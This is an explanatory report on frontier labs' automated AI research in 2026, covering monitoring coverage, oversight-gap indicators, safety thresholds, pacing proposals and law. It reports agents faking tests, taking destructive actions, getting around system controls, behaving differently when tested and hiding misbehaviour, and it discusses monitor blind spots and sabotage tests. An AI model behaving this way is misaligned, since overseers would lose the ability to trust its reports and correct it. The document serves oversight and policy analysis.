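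According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the live system blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. The other system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which went to people.

People therefore saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. They saw a much smaller share of all the agents' work, because monitoring flagged only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of agent activity. If that percentage refers to transcripts, the agents produced 50 to 100 million a week, and people saw between one in a million and one in two million of them. These figures leave out what researchers read while directing their own agents, which could be far more.

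As 杨 notes, the share of blocked decisions is not an error rate, so it doesn't show how often agents do something dangerous. It could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses most of what they do wrong, and some blocked actions may have been harmless.

The figures also don't show whether 50 transcripts a week is enough. If one in 100,000 of the 75 million weekly transcripts contained a serious problem, there would be 750 such cases a week. Even if all 50 transcripts that reached a person were among them, people would see less than 7 percent of them.

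Reading transcripts at random would help show what the monitors miss, but it works poorly for rare problems. If people read 3,000 random transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 has a problem they would recognise. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, they would have to read 300,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,250 people a full working week.

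Monitoring has also had gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the checks on finished work to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### How reliable the agents are

Bodkin and colleagues list bad behaviour that other researchers have documented in AI agents, including incomplete work, faked tests, destructive actions and getting around system controls. Staff who don't read what their agents produce are less likely to notice it.

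Incidents involving AI models can take months to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and did not find one January incident until August. In that time, a developer could train a new model and start using it for research.

Anthropic also paused the riskier environments in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error. Most of this training resumed after several weeks, but some environments remain closed until people can review them by hand. A shortage of time for human review can therefore delay training as well as code.

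Testing a model before using it for research only partly helps. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a test can make a model look more reliable than it is.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

An AI system that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. If a model that grades training examples gives high marks to answers that sound right but are wrong, the next model will learn to produce such answers. Bodkin and colleagues warn that developers may not detect this kind of flaw, and that removing it is expensive because they have to retrain the model.

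Anthropic's models occasionally show misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. The company worries that if each model builds the next, such behaviour might become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control of the models.

Whether a flaw grows depends on how much each generation of models amplifies it and how much of it developers remove. Suppose a flaw affects one answer in 10,000 and would double in frequency with each new model if nobody intervened. If developers remove 40 percent of it in each generation, it grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per generation and affects about one answer in 1,600 after ten generations. If they remove 60 percent, the factor is 0.8, and the flaw affects about one answer in 93,000 after ten generations. At two months per generation, ten generations would take 20 months.

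These numbers are invented, and a flaw might shrink even without correction. AIDE², the system that rewrites research agents, produced an agent that cheated less than the original, although nobody had selected for that. It is still a conjecture that flaws would compound over many generations of frontier models.

A flaw that developers don't know to look for is more worrying, because they won't remove any of it if their tests miss it. The risk is greater when the old model helps write the tests for the new one, because the model and the tests may have the same blind spot.

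### Whether safety research can keep up

Automation could also speed up AI safety research. Anthropic suggests that future models might find solutions to misalignment that people have not, or be wise enough to stop development if they can't. Chan and colleagues say that AI agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people, because they leave detailed records of their work and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. People who no longer write routine code could also spend more time checking research.

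Anthropic's agents far outperformed two researchers on a small safety problem, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Safety research can probably benefit a great deal from automation, but it would be risky to assume that it will benefit as much as the rest of AI research, mainly because safety is harder to measure than ability. AI improves fastest at tasks with quick and accurate tests. Solving a hard programming problem shows that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well in a safety test may behave differently elsewhere, or may be hiding its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers may use the time they save to make models more capable instead of checking them.

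Anthropic published figures showing that about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, according to IT之家. For R&D done by AI, the safety share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as some of the compute for safety classifiers. It also says safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety.

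A steady share of compute would not show that safety research was keeping up either. If automation made ordinary AI research four times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, safety research would fall behind even if it still received 6 percent of the compute. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the speed-up on safety teams with the speed-up on other teams, which would measure the gap more directly.

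### Signs that people are losing control

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki proposed that developers stay within certain limits until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI, a rule that requires a way to measure oversight.

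Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They propose 14 indicators. Seven mainly track automation and the speed of progress:

- scores on tests of AI research
- comparisons of AI with people and mixed teams
- staff surveys
- gains in compute efficiency
- the number of researchers and how their performance varies
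- the division of compute between activities
- the share of spending that goes to compute

The other seven say more about control:

| Indicator | What developers would record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | People usually adopt its recommendations unchanged |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | The list grows to include actions with serious consequences |
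| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review | Review time falls while AI output rises |
| Defects in AI work | Faults, how much review the work had, and when someone found them | More serious faults get past review, or take longer to find |
| Tests of oversight | How often it catches an AI told to sabotage research in a controlled test | It catches a smaller share |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as deception and cheating | They become more common |
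| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | They become more frequent or more serious |

The strongest evidence that people were losing control would be a falling catch rate in the controlled tests together with more serious defects that staff found only after approving the work. The number of subversion incidents found is harder to interpret because it can rise simply because monitoring improves. If a company finds 10 incidents when its monitors catch 20 percent, and 20 when they catch 40 percent, the real number is 50 both times.

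The most useful indicator of human control over goals is how large a role AI plays in high-stakes decisions. People may understate that role to protect their reputations, so a company could ask them to record their own choice before they see the AI's recommendation. If they nearly always switched to the AI's choice, even when it later proved wrong, their approval would be a weak check on the AI.

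Bodkin and colleagues object that the tests of oversight focus on automated systems rather than on whether the people involved understand the work. They add that Chan and colleagues set no clear level at which automation becomes excessive. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the team fails, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can explain it.

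A company would need few audits to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. Passing would not prove that a model is safe, though. The audits would require people to understand how the company built and tested a system, but not why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

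Outsiders would also need access to the results. After its assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the company had removed evidence, but some of that evidence was hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. These totals would protect secrets but could hide a failure at one company. If four developers caught 90 percent of the sabotage in controlled tests and a fifth caught only 40 percent, the industry average would still be 80 percent.

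## Company limits, laws and agreements to slow automated research

Warning signs protect people only if someone has to act on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets extra precautions for models with dangerous abilities. In 2026, companies, their employees and outside researchers also proposed limits for the whole industry.

### Thresholds the companies set themselves

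Anthropic's threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors in a filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions can both be right because the safety report assessed a single model, while the filing considered where the company's research was heading.

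METR's estimate shows how hard the threshold is to apply. It implies that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling, but it is too uncertain to show whether the company had reached the threshold.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The May 2025 version of its policy required stronger security at similar thresholds, along with a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

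OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then tighten security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

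*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI kept the High level for self-improvement, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests for it. The card lists tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement.

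Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. Both levels call for better security and a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which would mean the model had not reached even the first level.

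These thresholds differ. A developer whose research had become three times as fast because of AI would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not reached the speedup that OpenAI treats as a sign of a Critical model. Google gives no number for "substantially". Each company also measures its own progress and can change its own policy.

### From an option to pause to a speed limit

In June, Anthropic called for the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to agree in advance on what would start and end a pause, and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. According to a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, a single company could pause immediately, but this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned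 to discuss the idea with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing AI down, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. His alternative would bar the developer of the top-ranked model from using it for such research and give everyone else access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard thinks the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a rival could use the model to build a better one, so the rule would narrow the gap between developers without necessarily slowing them.

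In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees did not explain in their letter what pacing would involve. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tried to do so with 23 recommendations. It found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but less evidence about how dangerous this would be or whether pacing was the right response.

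IFP proposes that governments decide which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. For example, a developer that used 60% of its chips for automated research might move half of those to serving customers and testing safeguards. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

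IFP's recommendations would prepare for this without yet slowing anyone. Companies would publish more about how far they had automated their research, and Congress would protect whistleblowers and give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. IFP also recommends strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, funding ways to verify what AI companies are doing, and having the United States and China draft joint guidelines.

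Some of the recommendations may conflict. IFP wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and fewer obstacles to new American data centres, so that the United States has a longer lead and more time to manage the risks. China may see these measures as an attempt to win the race, which would make an agreement harder to reach. New data centres would also supply more chips for the research that pacing is meant to slow.

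Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September and announced further steps on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, resident outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic had also voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

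Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

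### Limits measured by how well a model predicts text

The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, so that people stay in charge. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they passed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

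Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair until someone proposes a numerical limit and says who may change it. If developers decide for themselves when they are confident enough to continue, they can raise the limit as fast as their models improve.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward earlier in November, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

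perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers to train a model whose perplexity on an agreed set of texts was below a certain value. This measure is appealing because it is a single number that tends to fall smoothly as developers add training compute.

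Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he gives the company's perplexity figures and offers to collaborate. He argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

A limit based on perplexity could fail to slow automated research, because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do AI research. A developer could also deliberately train a model to do badly on the agreed texts. Perplexity might help to limit pretraining, but a useful limit would also have to cover later training and include tests of what the finished model can do.

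### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods and data than it would have had in November.

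A waiting period does more, because it acts on the feedback loop itself:

| Wait before each new model can do capabilities research | Delay to AI that matches the best AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a wide range of outcomes. The second milestone is delayed more than the first because a wait matters more when progress is fast. If AI's research ability doubles every year, a model that is 14 days old is only 3 percent less capable than the newest. If it doubles every month, the older model is 27 percent less capable. With a 75-day wait, the gap would be 13 percent with yearly doubling and 82 percent with monthly doubling. The rule would therefore slow developers little now and most during an intelligence explosion.

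The forecast for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If the law defined that as a gain of five points on a capability index, a developer could make five upgrades of one point each without waiting. To prevent this, the rule would need to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

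The forecast also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is small, banning the newest model from research for two months would have little effect, but there would also be less acceleration to prevent.

A delay helps only if people use it to learn something. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An assessment of that kind would fit into a 90-day wait, but it would not fit into a 14-day wait unless evaluators already worked inside the company and knew its systems.

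### Who gains when a leader slows down

Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If the least careful developer then moved ahead, others would have to keep up, which would increase the competitive pressure that makes developers neglect safety.

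Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from this. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and relies on a slower pace at home, export controls and some coordination with China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Under his plan, if talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, which nobody can yet estimate well.

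The objection is weaker against some limits than others. When a leading company delays a model's release, rivals can't train on the model's answers, so they may slow down too. But if the company keeps using the model for its own research, its hidden advantage grows. Delaying internal use avoids this problem because it also slows the company's own research.

An agreement could also entrench the leading companies if it imposed expensive duties. A team of resident evaluators, for example, might cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Monitoring that adds 20 percent to computing costs, as OpenAI's new system does, would raise those costs by the same proportion for every developer. A cap on how capable models can be would help followers catch up, since only the leaders would have to stop.

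Competition law is a further obstacle to private agreements. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products looks much like a promise to restrict output. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share, but the companies would have to prove this.

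Developers run less antitrust risk if they share test methods but decide separately what to do with the results. Limits on training or release dates would be safer if they were set by law or covered by a specific exemption from Congress. A law would also bind companies that refused to join a private agreement.

### Why training is hard to verify

A frontier developer can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but finding the data centre is much easier than telling what the chips inside are doing. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the scale of this infrastructure makes any slowdown harder to monitor or enforce.

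Pretraining is the easiest activity to recognise because it uses many thousands of connected chips for weeks. Research experiments are harder to recognise because they are smaller and a company can spread them over several sites. Reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, and this uses the same kind of computation as answering customers. An inspector who measured only power use could confuse the two.

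Inspectors would have to make this distinction to enforce a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which Lifland prefers to rules based on a model's abilities. To enforce a waiting period, they would instead have to know which model the staff had used and for what purpose. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research on capabilities, but a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

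In principle, inspectors could check a company's records by repeating a random sample of its computations. If a company disguised 1 percent of its computing as customer service, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one disguised job. But the inspectors would need trustworthy records and access to the code and weights, which companies guard closely. Even METR, which Anthropic invited in, had to leave out much of its evidence, and a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory would face far more suspicion.

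IFP therefore wants CAISI and the industry to develop verification technology together, test it on real hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help. Such monitoring might reveal a huge new data centre, but would probably not show whether an existing one had switched from serving customers to research.

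### What the law requires of models inside a company

Most AI laws apply when a company offers a product to others, but a model can speed up research long before it is released. California has gone furthest in covering that earlier period. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

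The law gives a developer 15 days to report that a model has deceived it to escape control, if this happened outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not limit how quickly a company may automate its research, and it does not let the state stop a training run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers.

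The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A developer could argue that a model which only helps build its successor is exempt, but a regulator might answer that the successor is a product and the older model was essential to it.

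Congress has passed no comparable law. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and states have led AI regulation so far, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The law would let the government block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if the risk was unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects officials to have to make contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

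Amodei also backs three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The bills aim to restrict or track what other countries can obtain, and would not regulate how American companies use their own models.

### What would show that a limit can be enforced

The verifiable data centre that IFP proposes would allow a direct test of whether inspectors can find forbidden training runs without seeing a company's secrets. One team would run ordinary customer services and approved research there, and secretly add forbidden runs for the inspectors to find. If the inspectors caught all of 20 hidden runs, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 86 percent of similar ones. They would also need few false alarms, because in a centre with 10,000 jobs a day, a system that wrongly flagged 1 percent would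 produce about 100 false alarms a day.

Anthropic could make its 14-day wait testable much sooner. Its resident evaluators could check the access records for each new model and read a random sample of staff requests to it. They could then publish how many requests broke the rule and how many they could not classify as safety or capabilities research. If they could not classify many requests, the law would need to distinguish the two kinds of research more clearly before it could impose a wait on every company.

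A limit also has to hold when keeping it hurts the company's business. Anthropic says it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment by January. Its decision would be much better evidence that the limit holds if the company published its standard beforehand, let outside evaluators judge whether it had met that standard, and extended the delay if they found it had not, even if a competitor had just released a better model.
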